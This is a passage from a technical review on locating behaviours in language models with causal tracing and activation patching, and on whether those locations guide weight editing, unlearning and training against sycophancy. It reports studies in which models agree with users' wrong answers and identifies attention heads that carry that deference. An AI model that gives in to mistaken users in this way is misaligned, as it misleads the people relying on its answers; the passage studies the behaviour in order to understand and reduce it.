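LLaDA's rank correlation of 0.98 also calls for some caution. A four-layer window fits into the model's 32 layers in 29 positions, but neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, and the tracing scores come from ten-layer windows that overlap even more. Both curves are therefore smooth, and two smooth curves that rise and fall in roughly the same place will have a high rank correlation. The curves do agree in broad shape, but the 29 positions are not independent confirmations. The researchers also traced one set of facts and edited another, so their result applies to averages and is compatible with the weak fact-by-fact relation that Hase and colleagues found.

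### Why agreement between localization methods is not enough

Tracing restores an activation, knockout removes one, and gradient attribution estimates the effect of a small change, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to affect all three in the same way. But all three measure how much the model's existing answer depends on an activation, so the high correlations between them do not show where an edit can produce a different answer.

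Tracing predicted editing success least well in Dream, even though the localization methods agreed with each other more closely there than in LLaDA. Agreement between methods makes it more likely that they have correctly located the existing behaviour, but testing whether those locations are good places to edit requires making the edits.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* proposes using gradients for both the old and the new answer to choose which layers to edit. Unlike a trace of the old answer, gradients for the new answer contain information about the intended change.

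In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing more clearly failed to identify the best place to edit, though this result concerns tokens rather than layers. Tracing had its strongest effect at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token, the usual default, and 65% at the first token after the subject.

The researchers chose layers for their other experiments by sweeping rather than tracing. They ranked windows of layers by efficacy and by generalization to reworded prompts, then added the two ranks. The best windows were layers 1 to 4 for LLaMA, 4 to 7 for both LLaDA and Dream, and 7 to 10 for Qwen. Dream and Qwen differed even though Dream started from Qwen's weights. The researchers excluded specificity, which measures whether facts about similar subjects survive, because the windows with the highest specificity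 tended to be those where edits had too little effect.

### Fine-tuning one site at a time

MEMIT calculates its weight changes with a formula designed for MLP layers, so results from a layer sweep with MEMIT may not apply to fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning at every layer of three autoregressive models.

Yang and colleagues first had to correct a problem with how researchers usually fine-tune for editing. Most implementations train on one fact until the model has learned it and then move on to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. They instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method on 1,000 ZSRE questions from 58.7% to 99.8% without changing which weights it trained. A poor training procedure can therefore make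 a site look unsuitable for editing.

They used the corrected procedure to fine-tune five sets of weights in every layer separately: the whole layer, its attention weights, its MLP weights, the MLP's up-projection matrix, and the MLP's down-projection matrix, which is the one ROME edits. This gave 160 sites in LLaMA-3-8B. They scored each site on reliability (success on the edited question), generalization to rewordings, and capability, which combined tests of mathematics, general knowledge and translation.

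Reliability was nearly perfect almost everywhere, in both attention and MLP weights. Training a whole layer, all of its attention weights, or its whole MLP occasionally did worse at particular layers, while training the down-projection was the most stable. Generalization varied much more. It was highest around layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle of the network, and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability also had early and late peaks, but was higher in the later layers. Training larger parts of the model led to better generalization, while training a single MLP matrix did less damage to other abilities.

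Yang and colleagues prioritized capability, partly because extra training examples can improve generalization. They therefore chose the down-projection in layer 22 for LLaMA-3-8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. In general, they recommend a down-projection in the later layers, which also worked well in Qwen, though it was not the best site there. If they had prioritized generalization, they would probably have recommended earlier layers.

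Yang and colleagues did not measure causal localization in this sweep, but two of their models also appear in the diffusion study. In LLaMA-3-8B, tracing pointed to early-to-middle layers and MEMIT worked best at layers 1 to 4, whereas Yang and colleagues chose layer 22 of 32 for fine-tuning. The choices were much closer in Qwen2.5-7B, with layers 7 to 10 for MEMIT and layer 6 for fine-tuning. The large gap in LLaMA may come from the editing method or from the weight that Yang and colleagues gave to capability. Either way, the best layer to edit may depend on the editor's method or priorities, which do not affect the causal trace.

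In other sweeps too, success varied less across layers than generalization did. In DiffuLLaMA, another model in the diffusion study, MEMIT's success rate ranged from 86% to 96% across five windows in the first 12 layers, while its score on reworded prompts ranged from 42% to 67%. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in the traced layers and 94.8% in the last three layers. On one of the study's two generalization measures, the traced layers scored 75.0% and the last three scored 70.9%.

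### What the model learns at each depth

Factual edits are only one kind of change. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B five: a new word for an existing concept, a new fact, a rule about when to respond in a certain way, a causal rule, and a procedure with ordered steps. They trained LoRA adapters in eight early, eight middle or eight late layers, or in all 32 layers at once, and measured three outcomes:

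- **Acquisition** is accuracy on new and reworded questions about what the model learned.
- **Transfer** is accuracy when the model has to apply it to examples that go beyond the training pattern.
- **Boundedness** is accuracy on similar-looking prompts where it should not apply.

The table gives their results for three of the five tasks, in percent. A few values follow from differences that they report between conditions.

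| Task | Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word | early | 97.2 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| New word | all | 99.7 | 84.9 | 39.7 |
| Behavioural rule | middle | 88.0 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Behavioural rule | late | 93.1 | 87.5 | 64.2 |
| Behavioural rule | all | 94.0 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| Causal rule | middle | 98.5 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Causal rule | all | 100.0 | 80.2 | 50.0 |

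Training only the early layers seems almost as good as training the whole network for acquiring a new word, but the model could then apply the word to new kinds of examples less than half as often. However, training all layers made the model use the word more often where it did not belong.

The behavioural rule is the closest of the five to sycophancy, because the model has to learn both a response and when to give it. Late layers were somewhat better for learning the response, and middle layers were much better for learning when to withhold it. Similarly, a model trained against sycophancy should stand by a correct answer but still accept a valid correction. A test with only mistaken users would measure whether the model learned to stand by correct answers, but would miss a model that also rejects valid corrections.

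When Ramnauth and Scassellati restricted training to one of three groups of layers, models learned facts best in the late layers, with 52.1% acquisition and 63.1% transfer, compared with 32.4% and 20.4% in the early layers. Training all layers reached 89.6% and 82.0%, but training only the late layers was better at keeping the new fact from spreading to other prompts. Late layers had higher transfer than early layers in all five models tested. This does not necessarily contradict causal tracing, which usually finds facts in early-to-middle MLP layers, because the study did no tracing and used LoRA to teach new facts, whereas ROME and MEMIT overwrite facts that the model already knows.

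Adapters in all 32 layers have four times as many parameters as adapters in eight, which might explain some of their advantage. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore repeated the experiments with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and the main patterns largely remained. Middle layers also did better than late layers on the boundedness of behavioural rules in all five models. But the model accounted for 34.2% of the variation in their overall results, more than the type of task, which accounted for 25.0%. They had chosen the amount of training for each task on Llama and used the same amount for the other models, so some of the variation between models may reflect too little training rather than a real difference in the best layers.

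### Removing knowledge

Findings on localization conflict in unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing favours components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and that edits should target the MLP layers that retrieve it. To find these fact-lookup layers, they used facts about which sport an athlete plays and looked for where a simple classifier reading the model's activations rapidly became better at identifying the sport. They then fine-tuned these layers and compared the results with fine-tuning other components, including random ones. When they changed the sports of individual athletes, the fact-lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the others, with accuracy more than 40% higher. When they retrained the edited models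 on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half, up to 63% of the removed knowledge returned after edits to causally traced components, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Several localization methods based on the model's output, including causal tracing, often did no better than training the whole model. However, when the task was to edit the facts about every athlete in one sport, most choices of components performed about equally.

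Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose where facts would be stored instead of trying to locate them afterward. They taught two models a set of invented facts by training only a random 10% of the value vectors in the MLP layers, then tried to erase the facts by training either those vectors or a different random 10%. They compared the two choices in both models, using four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, for a total of 16 comparisons. None showed a statistically significant difference (the lowest p-value was 0.31), so knowing exactly where training had put the facts gave no detectable advantage.

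In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the personal data of invented people into preselected weights of two models. Existing unlearning methods targeted those weights very imprecisely, and attacks could still recover the data. A simple method that targeted the right weights erased the data well and resisted such attacks.

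Two differences in design could explain the conflict. Boglioni and colleagues put the profiles to forget and the profiles to keep in separate weights, so an edit at the right location doesn't change the weights for the profiles to keep. Lee and colleagues trained the facts to keep through all of the model's weights, so an edit at either location could damage them. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether erased data could return, as Guo and colleagues did, while Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention. Edits may suppress an answer at many locations but remove the underlying knowledge at fewer. Neither experiment with planted knowledge shows that activation patching would find the right location in an ordinary model.

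### What location can predict

The diffusion study compares causal localization with edits throughout a network, and its results differ between its two main models. Nobody traced the models in most of the other sweeps, so we cannot tell whether tracing would have predicted the best sites. These sweeps do show how much the success of an edit depends on its site, which is what tracing would have to predict. If success means giving the new answer to the question used in training, edits at most sites often work, so even a perfect localization method could add little.

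Location matters more for reworded questions, side effects and relearning, and the best site for one of these can be a poor site for another. Causal tracing does not necessarily do better on these stricter measures. Tracing scores were poor predictors of ROME's paraphrase scores, and causally traced components were among the worst choices in Guo and colleagues' relearning test. The results of editing located sycophancy heads could likewise depend on whether a trial measures agreement on familiar prompts, resistance to new kinds of pressure, or whether the model accepts a correction when the user is right.

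## Why patching and weight editing can disagree

Edits often work at sites with low tracing scores. Part of the reason is how patching and training each depend on the output's sensitivity to a component. Patching multiplies this sensitivity by the difference in the component's activation between two prompts, while training multiplies it by the component's input.

### The factor they share

Take again a component with input x and output h = Wx, and let M measure the behaviour, for example as the logit for giving in to the user minus the logit for standing firm. On a given prompt, the gradient g = ∂M/∂h gives the change in M per unit change in each entry of h. If h changes by a small amount Δh, M changes by about g · Δh, the sum of each entry's sensitivity times its change. This first-order approximation treats M as linear in h near the current activation.

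Patching replaces h with h′, the component's activation on another prompt, so Δh is h′ − h:

patching effect ≈ g · (h′ − h)

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies attribution patching, which uses this formula as a fast substitute for exact patching. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes g. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component.

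Training changes W. If the weight in row i and column j rises by a small amount ε, entry i of h rises by εxⱼ, because that weight multiplies entry j of the input. M then rises by about gᵢ × εxⱼ. The gradient for this weight is therefore gᵢxⱼ, and for the whole matrix it is

∂M/∂W = gxᵀ

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same product for language models and sums one such product per prompt token. For a single token, a small training step that subtracts η times this gradient from W lowers M by about η|g|²|x|².

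Both formulas contain g, so where g is zero, neither a small patch nor a small edit has any effect. This would explain why ROME failed in the last layer of GPT-J. ROME changes the MLP output at the last subject token, and no later attention layer can move that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

Where g is not zero, the two scores can rank components differently. The component applies the same weights to both prompts, so h′ − h = W(x′ − x). The patching effect is therefore zero if the component's input is the same on both prompts, or if its current weights map the difference to zero. Training can still change M in either case.

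### A worked illustration

In an invented model, two units determine a sycophancy score, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a higher score means a stronger tendency to give in. The weights (w₁, w₂) are (4, 0). The inputs (x₁, x₂) are (1, 1) on a challenge prompt and (0, 1) on a neutral prompt, which asks the same question without the challenge. The score is therefore 4 on the challenge prompt and 0 on the neutral one.

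Suppose we patch each unit's output from the neutral run into the challenge run. Unit 1's output falls from 4 to 0, which removes the whole score. Unit 2's output is 0 on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. Patching therefore identifies only unit 1. But on the challenge prompt, the score's gradients with respect to w₁ and w₂ are x₁ and x₂, which are both 1, so lowering either weight by the same amount reduces the score equally.

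| Edit | Weights afterwards | Challenge score | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Set w₁ to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set w₂ to −4 | (4, −4) | 0 | −4 |
| Train both weights on the challenge prompt only | (2, −2) | 0 | −2 |
| Train both weights on both prompts | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Train only w₂ on both prompts | (4, −2) | 2 | −2 |

The trained rows assume gradient descent on the squared score, with a target of 0 on each training prompt.

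The location of an edit can matter more for its side effects than for its success. Setting w₁ to 0 and setting w₂ to −4 remove the behaviour equally well, but the second edit also changes the output on the neutral prompt from 0 to −4. A researcher who tested only the challenge prompt would conclude that patching didn't help in choosing a site. Testing both prompts would show that patching had found the better site, w₁.

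An edit to w₂ can still fail. If x₂ is 0 on the challenge prompt, changing w₂ has no effect there, because w₂ is multiplied by zero. Patching gives unit 2 a score of 0 in this case too, so we cannot tell from the score whether training could use the unit.

Patching can also miss a site that is as good to edit as the one it finds. Suppose there is a third unit with a weight of 0, whose input is 1 on the challenge prompt and 0 on the neutral one. Its output is 0 on both prompts, so its patching score is 0. Yet setting its weight to −4 would remove the sycophancy without affecting the neutral prompt.

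### How far the approximation holds

A patch can be a large change, and a linear approximation may then estimate its effect poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared first-order estimates with exact patching scores for the connections between components and found an R² of 0.27. The estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error comes from curvature, which a second-order term can capture. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. The formulas therefore explain why the two rankings can differ, but they do not reliably predict the size of a particular effect.

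Kramár and colleagues describe how a first-order estimate of a patch's effect can fail for attention heads. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query barely changes that attention, so the gradient is close to zero. The estimate can then miss the effect of a patch large enough to move the attention elsewhere. In training, the gradient for the weights that direct the head's attention would also be small at first, so patching could give a high score to a head whose attention is slow to retrain.

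*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared small changes to an MLP layer's weights with small changes to its activations. Changing the layer's input could reproduce the effects of most weight changes, but not of a change to the layer's last matrix. Changing its output could reproduce that too. Trained shifts to the output of whole transformer layers came, on average, within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Activation changes can therefore do much of what fine-tuning does, but these changes were trained for that purpose, whereas patching copies whatever difference exists between two prompts.

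### Carrying a signal and producing it

A component may also matter because it passes on a signal that earlier weights produced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight Patching* by comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Using the same prompt in both models, they copied either a component's activation or its weights from the trained model into the base model. They then measured how much each replacement restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction.

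On a task that requires answers in capital letters, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching more often identified individual MLP units in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads ranked highest by activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads collect and route a signal that the earlier units help to produce. When they traced the inputs of the top 20 heads backwards, the units they reached overlapped by about 35% on average with those weight patching had found directly.

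Similarly, the heads that path patching links to sycophancy could carry the user's objection into the reply even if the model learned to defer in other weights. But the experiment locates the weights where earlier training stored a behaviour, and new training might remove that behaviour more easily by changing different weights. The method also copied only two of each head's weight matrices, so it may have understated the role of heads.

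### Overriding other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override others, which is possible because layers add their outputs together. Suppose three layers add 1, 6 and 1 to the old answer's lead over the new one, for a total of 8. Patching identifies the middle layer because it contributes the most. If an edit makes the last layer add −9 instead, the total becomes −2 and the new answer wins, even though the middle layer still contributes 6 to the old one. An edit to an earlier layer can have the same effect if later layers pass its contribution on, or if it changes what they compute.

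Patching can overlook influences that pass through several components. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is falling and survives because of ducking, but who would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, changing one head may change a later head that affects the answer, yet leave the answer unchanged. Mueller suggests that researchers who only want to edit a model may be able to ignore components with no direct effect on the output. Sun and colleagues' result suggests that ignoring them works better for disrupting a behaviour than for creating one.

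### Self-repair after an ablation

The compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured between attention layers also occurs between individual heads. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over after the heads that help the model pick the right name were ablated. They suspected that models learn to compensate from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

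In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to more models and to ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between a logit's actual change when a head is ablated and the change expected from losing the head's direct effect alone. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect.

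Part of the effect comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales everything up by a factor of 1.02. After the ablation, the logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough figure. Another part comes from the MLP layers, whose counteraction weakens after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues also saw this weakening, and Rushing and Nanda traced it partly to a small number of units.

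Path patching of the direct effect excludes compensation by other components, which can occur after a weight edit. Training that weakens a head ranked high by path patching may therefore have less effect than expected. Fine-tuning partly counters this because it computes its loss with the compensation in place and can keep adjusting the trained heads. But untrained heads could still respond to the signal that triggers deference if it remains in the residual stream.

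Rushing and Nanda think self-repair rarely hides the most important components, since a few have much larger effects than the rest. It is more likely to change which borderline components researchers select. This matters when researchers train dozens of heads, because the choice of lower-ranked heads may be close to arbitrary.

### Different measures of success

Patching and training share the factor g only if they use the same output measure. Patching often uses the difference between two answers' logits. The gradient of this measure with respect to the logits is 1 for one answer, −1 for the other, and 0 for every other token. Fine-tuning usually minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the target token. Katz and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss is p − 1 for the target's logit and equals the token's probability for every other logit.

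Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, the user's wrong answer 0.2, and all other tokens together 0.5. The loss gradients with respect to the logits are then −0.7 for the right answer, 0.2 for the wrong one, and 0.5 in total for the rest. More than two thirds of the downward push on the logits therefore applies to tokens that the patching measure ignores. As a result, training could favour heads that affect the wording or format of a reply over heads that affect which of the two answers the model gives. Fine-tuning also usually sums the loss over all the tokens of a reply, whereas a patching score may cover only one.

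Averaging across prompts can also make patching and weight editing disagree. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute size of a component's effects so that positive and negative effects do not cancel, whereas training averages gradients with their signs. A head that increases deference on some prompts and reduces it on others could therefore rank high by absolute effect but have training gradients that mostly cancel.

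The prompts also matter, because both g and x depend on them. This fits the exception in Fact Forcing, where fine-tuning used the same noised inputs as tracing and the tracing scores predicted slightly more of fine-tuning's success.

### From one fact to dozens of heads

Factual editing and pinpoint tuning differ in ways that could affect how useful localization is for choosing what to edit. The comparisons below are arguments based on the account above, not experimental findings.

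Localization should predict editing success better when the edit trains dozens of attention heads instead of one MLP layer, provided the heads are a small share of the total. An MLP layer can write a wide range of vectors into the residual stream, which may help explain why ROME worked at so many depths. A single head writes through fewer dimensions, and its output depends on the tokens it attends to. If it picks up nothing about the user's challenge, it resembles unit 2 in the illustration, and training it can reduce deference only by also changing responses to neutral prompts. However, a larger random selection of heads is more likely to include useful ones, and scores for single heads may not predict their joint effect. Wang and Veitch also found a single head where editing worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model, so a small site is not always a serious limitation.

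Patching should also be a better guide to editing when the goal is to suppress a habit rather than insert new content. Tracing an old fact gives no information about the new answer, but patching a habit identifies components that currently help produce it, and weakening them may be enough. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, ablating the highest-ranked heads disrupted instruction following even though restoring them did little to create it. The advantage may be small, because erasing a fact is also a form of suppression, and tracing scores barely predicted how well ROME or MEMIT could erase facts. Training against sycophancy also involves more than suppression if the model still has to accept valid corrections.

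Using many varied examples instead of one fact should narrow the gap. Averaging patching scores over many prompts reduces noise, and a varied training set penalizes edits with side effects. In the illustration, training on both prompts produced the same weights as editing the unit that patching found. But longer training can move the weights far from those of the model that was patched, which makes the original scores less informative. And if every training example contains a mistaken challenge, nothing penalizes the model for becoming stubborn in general. Training could then produce weights like (2, −2), which remove the sycophancy but also change the answers to neutral questions.

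## What patching finds when the behaviour is sycophancy

Pinpoint tuning needs a list of heads to train. The list is most useful if it stays roughly the same across different wordings of user pressure and different methods of finding the heads. Several groups have localized sycophancy in open models, some by layer and some by head, and their results only partly agree.

### When the user's answer takes over

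Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied sycophancy layer by layer. They added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. This rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

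The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The logit lens shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer, by multiplying the residual stream after that layer by the model's final matrix. When the prompt included no user opinion, a preference for the right answer emerged around layers 16 to 19. When it included one, the model never strongly preferred the right answer, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. The predictions for the two prompts differed most around layer 23. Wang and colleagues therefore describe two stages, a shift in the preferred answer followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. They also report that patching activations at critical layers can reduce sycophancy.

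However, the logit lens detects a signal only once it has taken the form of an answer, so the user's opinion could have arrived earlier in another form. The account also identifies layers rather than individual heads, and each layer of this model has 32.

### Three runs of the same question

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, addressed both problems. They are a different group from Chen, Huang and colleagues, who proposed pinpoint tuning. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on MMLU questions about science, medicine and engineering, and ran each question in three versions. Suppose the right answer is (D), helium:

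- **Plain run:** the prompt contains only the question and its four choices, and the model answers (D).
- **Deceptive run:** the user also states a belief that the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model answers (B).
- **Label-swapped run:** the user states no opinion, but the labels (B) and (D) change places while the text of the choices stays where it was. Helium is now (B), so the model answers (B) and is right.

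The label-swapped run is a control. The answer moves from (D) to (B) in both altered runs, but an opinion causes the move only in the deceptive run. A component that matters in both runs probably helps to output an answer of any kind, while one that matters only in the deceptive run probably carries the opinion.

Every prompt ends with the beginning of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's choice. The researchers copied activations at this last position from the plain run into each altered run. To measure the effect, they took Δ, the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer, and calculated

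normalized logit difference = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered)

With invented values of 6 for the plain run, −2 for the deceptive run and 4 after the patch, the score is (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The scale is the same as in the Prado example, but with logits instead of probabilities.

Chen, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in the plain run and still answered correctly when the labels or the texts of the choices were swapped. This makes it less likely that the located heads reflect uncertainty rather than deference. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions also had to make the model switch to the wrong answer, which happened with Llama on 32.8% of the questions it could answer. If several wrong opinions worked, they used the one with the strongest effect.

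They first patched the whole residual stream, one layer at a time. In Llama, patching from the plain run into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the model retrieves an answer there. Patching into the deceptive run had an effect from around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before any answer did, and well before the logit lens showed the user's answer taking over. Someone who used only the logit lens to choose layers for training could easily start too late to affect how the opinion reaches the last token.

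### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Patching individual heads separated them into two groups. From layer 17 onwards, heads that had a large effect in the deceptive run also tended to have one in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. Chen, Ying and colleagues call the strongest of these "answer retrieval heads". Before layer 17, the correlation was 0.26, and a few heads had a large effect only in the deceptive run. The researchers call these few "opinion heads".

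The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a head's output. In the deceptive run, probes on the opinion heads could predict the user's answer but predicted the right answer poorly. Probes on the answer retrieval heads could predict whichever answer the model was going to give.

Opinion heads seem to pass on a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer. To test this, the researchers took pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied a head's output from one question into the other. If the output contained an answer, that answer should become more probable in the new prompt. This happened with answer retrieval heads, but the effect of opinion heads was only about a fifth as large.

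This difference between the two kinds of head could affect which heads pinpoint tuning selects. Opinion heads influence the answer largely through later heads, and the logit lens cannot decode the signal they write, so their direct effect on the answer's logit is probably small. Path patching that measures only direct effects would tend to rank answer retrieval heads above them. But answer retrieval heads help produce every answer, so training them seems more likely than training opinion heads to change replies to neutral questions. This is an inference from the map, since Chen, Ying and colleagues did not train any heads.

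### How many heads carry the opinion

The researchers patched the opinion heads cumulatively, starting with the head that had the largest individual effect, to see how much of the sycophancy the heads account for together. They also ablated opinion heads one at a time. The last two columns of the table show the largest accuracy changes, in percentage points, from ablating any single head.

| Model | Heads patched | Sycophantic answers remaining | Largest gain in the deceptive run | Largest loss in the plain run |
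|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 | 5.3 |

All three models started at 100%, because the researchers had selected questions on which the model gave in. Llama's fall to 13.5% therefore measures how much of its existing sycophancy depends on the four heads, out of 1,024, not how much less often it would give in to ordinary users. Patching more heads made little further difference in Llama, but patching another ten in Gemma reduced the figure from 23.0% to 13.1%, so the signal is spread more widely in Gemma.

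When Chen, Ying and colleagues ablated several heads at once, they ranked the heads by how well the model did on the plain and deceptive runs together after losing each one, instead of using the patching order. They did this because patching from the plain run replaces only the part of a head's output that varies with the opinion, while ablation also removes anything else the head does. A head can therefore carry a strong opinion signal and still be a poor choice for removal. Training has a similar problem, because a change to a head's weights applies whether or not the user has expressed an opinion. With the new ranking, ablating a small set of heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain runs.

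### Different wording and different pressure

The opinion heads might respond only to a particular prompt format, such as a letter naming one of four choices, so Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other kinds of pressure. The table compares the early heads' scores in Llama under each kind of pressure with their scores in the original format. For "Are you sure?", the comparison is instead with a conversation in which the user objects and names an alternative.

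| Form of pressure | Correlation of head scores | Heads shared by the two top tens |
|---|---|---|
| A trivia question without answer choices | 0.85 | 8 |
| An objection that names another answer, after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| A description of the wrong answer that avoids its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" with no alternative | 0.27 | 4 |

One description replaced "hydrogen" with "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The same heads carried the opinion when it was worded this way, so they cannot simply be copying words from the prompt. None of the top ten heads met the usual criteria for an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

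The bare challenge depended largely on other heads, though an overlap of four is well above the average of about 0.2 expected for two random sets of ten from the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16. Some heads also had opposite effects in the two settings. Patching them moved the model further from its original answer when the user named an alternative, but helped restore that answer after a bare challenge. Probes could read the original, correct answer from several of these heads after the bare challenge, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it.

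Mistral showed the same contrast between named answers and bare challenges. Gemma gave in to a bare challenge on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly. The resulting 12 examples were too few for the analysis.

When the user states an answer, patching finds a fairly stable set of heads within each model. Training only those heads might do little about sycophantic responses to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", and using bare challenges to locate heads might miss much of the pathway that carries a named answer.

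### Heads whose removal increases sycophancy

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used a different comparison and found heads that can have the opposite effect. In Pandey's prompts, the user always states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The stated answer is wrong in one set of prompts and right in the other. For each head, Pandey averaged the output at the last token over each set and ranked the heads by the size of the difference:

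score = ‖W_O(v̄_wrong − v̄_right)‖

Here v̄ is the average of what the head gathers from the tokens it attends to, W_O is the matrix that writes that average into the residual stream, and the vertical bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

Pandey ranked the heads again using prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for false statements. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, whether or not a user is asking for agreement.

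Zeroing the output of the 13 shared heads raised Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%. If the heads signal that the user is wrong, zeroing them would make the model less likely to disagree.

The effect went the other way in Qwen3-8B, where silencing the 25 shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Qwen agreed with every wrong opinion before the heads were silenced, so its rate could only fall, but the logits moved in the same direction. The score can't be used to predict such a reversal because it is the length of a vector, which reflects how much a head's output changes when the user is wrong but not whether the change makes agreement more or less likely.

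Another of Pandey's experiments is hard to reconcile with the result in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey ablated all 208 heads and then restored the highest-ranked shared heads. Restoring two was enough to bring sycophancy back to at least its normal level, although silencing all 13 shared heads in the intact model had increased it. These results could both hold if the two heads act differently from the other eleven, or if a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. A model with almost all its attention heads removed is also a poor guide to how the intact model works.

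Pandey compared the shared heads with random heads with equally large output weights. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised the logit for agreeing relative to the logit for disagreeing by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the random heads. In Mistral-7B, the shared heads had only slightly more effect than the random ones (0.45 compared with 0.31). The ranking was only a rough substitute for activation patching. In the three models where Pandey patched each head separately, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 of the top 15 heads by patching for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for false statements.

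### How two methods can find opposite heads

Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than opinion, because Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones. An invented model with two heads shows why this comparison matters. Each number in the table is how far a head pushes the model towards agreeing with the user, and the model agrees when the total is above 0.

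| Head | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Correct opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, carries the user's opinion | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, signals an error | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The method used by Chen, Ying and colleagues copies a head's output from the run with no opinion into the run with a wrong opinion. Copying head A's output lowers the total from 2 to −3, so the model stops agreeing and A gets a high score. Copying head B's output raises the total to 5, so B gets a negative score.

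Pandey's method instead compares the wrong opinion with the correct one. Head A has the same output in both cases, so its score is 0. Head B's output differs by 3, which ranks it first. Silencing B raises the total from 2 to 5 and makes the model more sycophantic.

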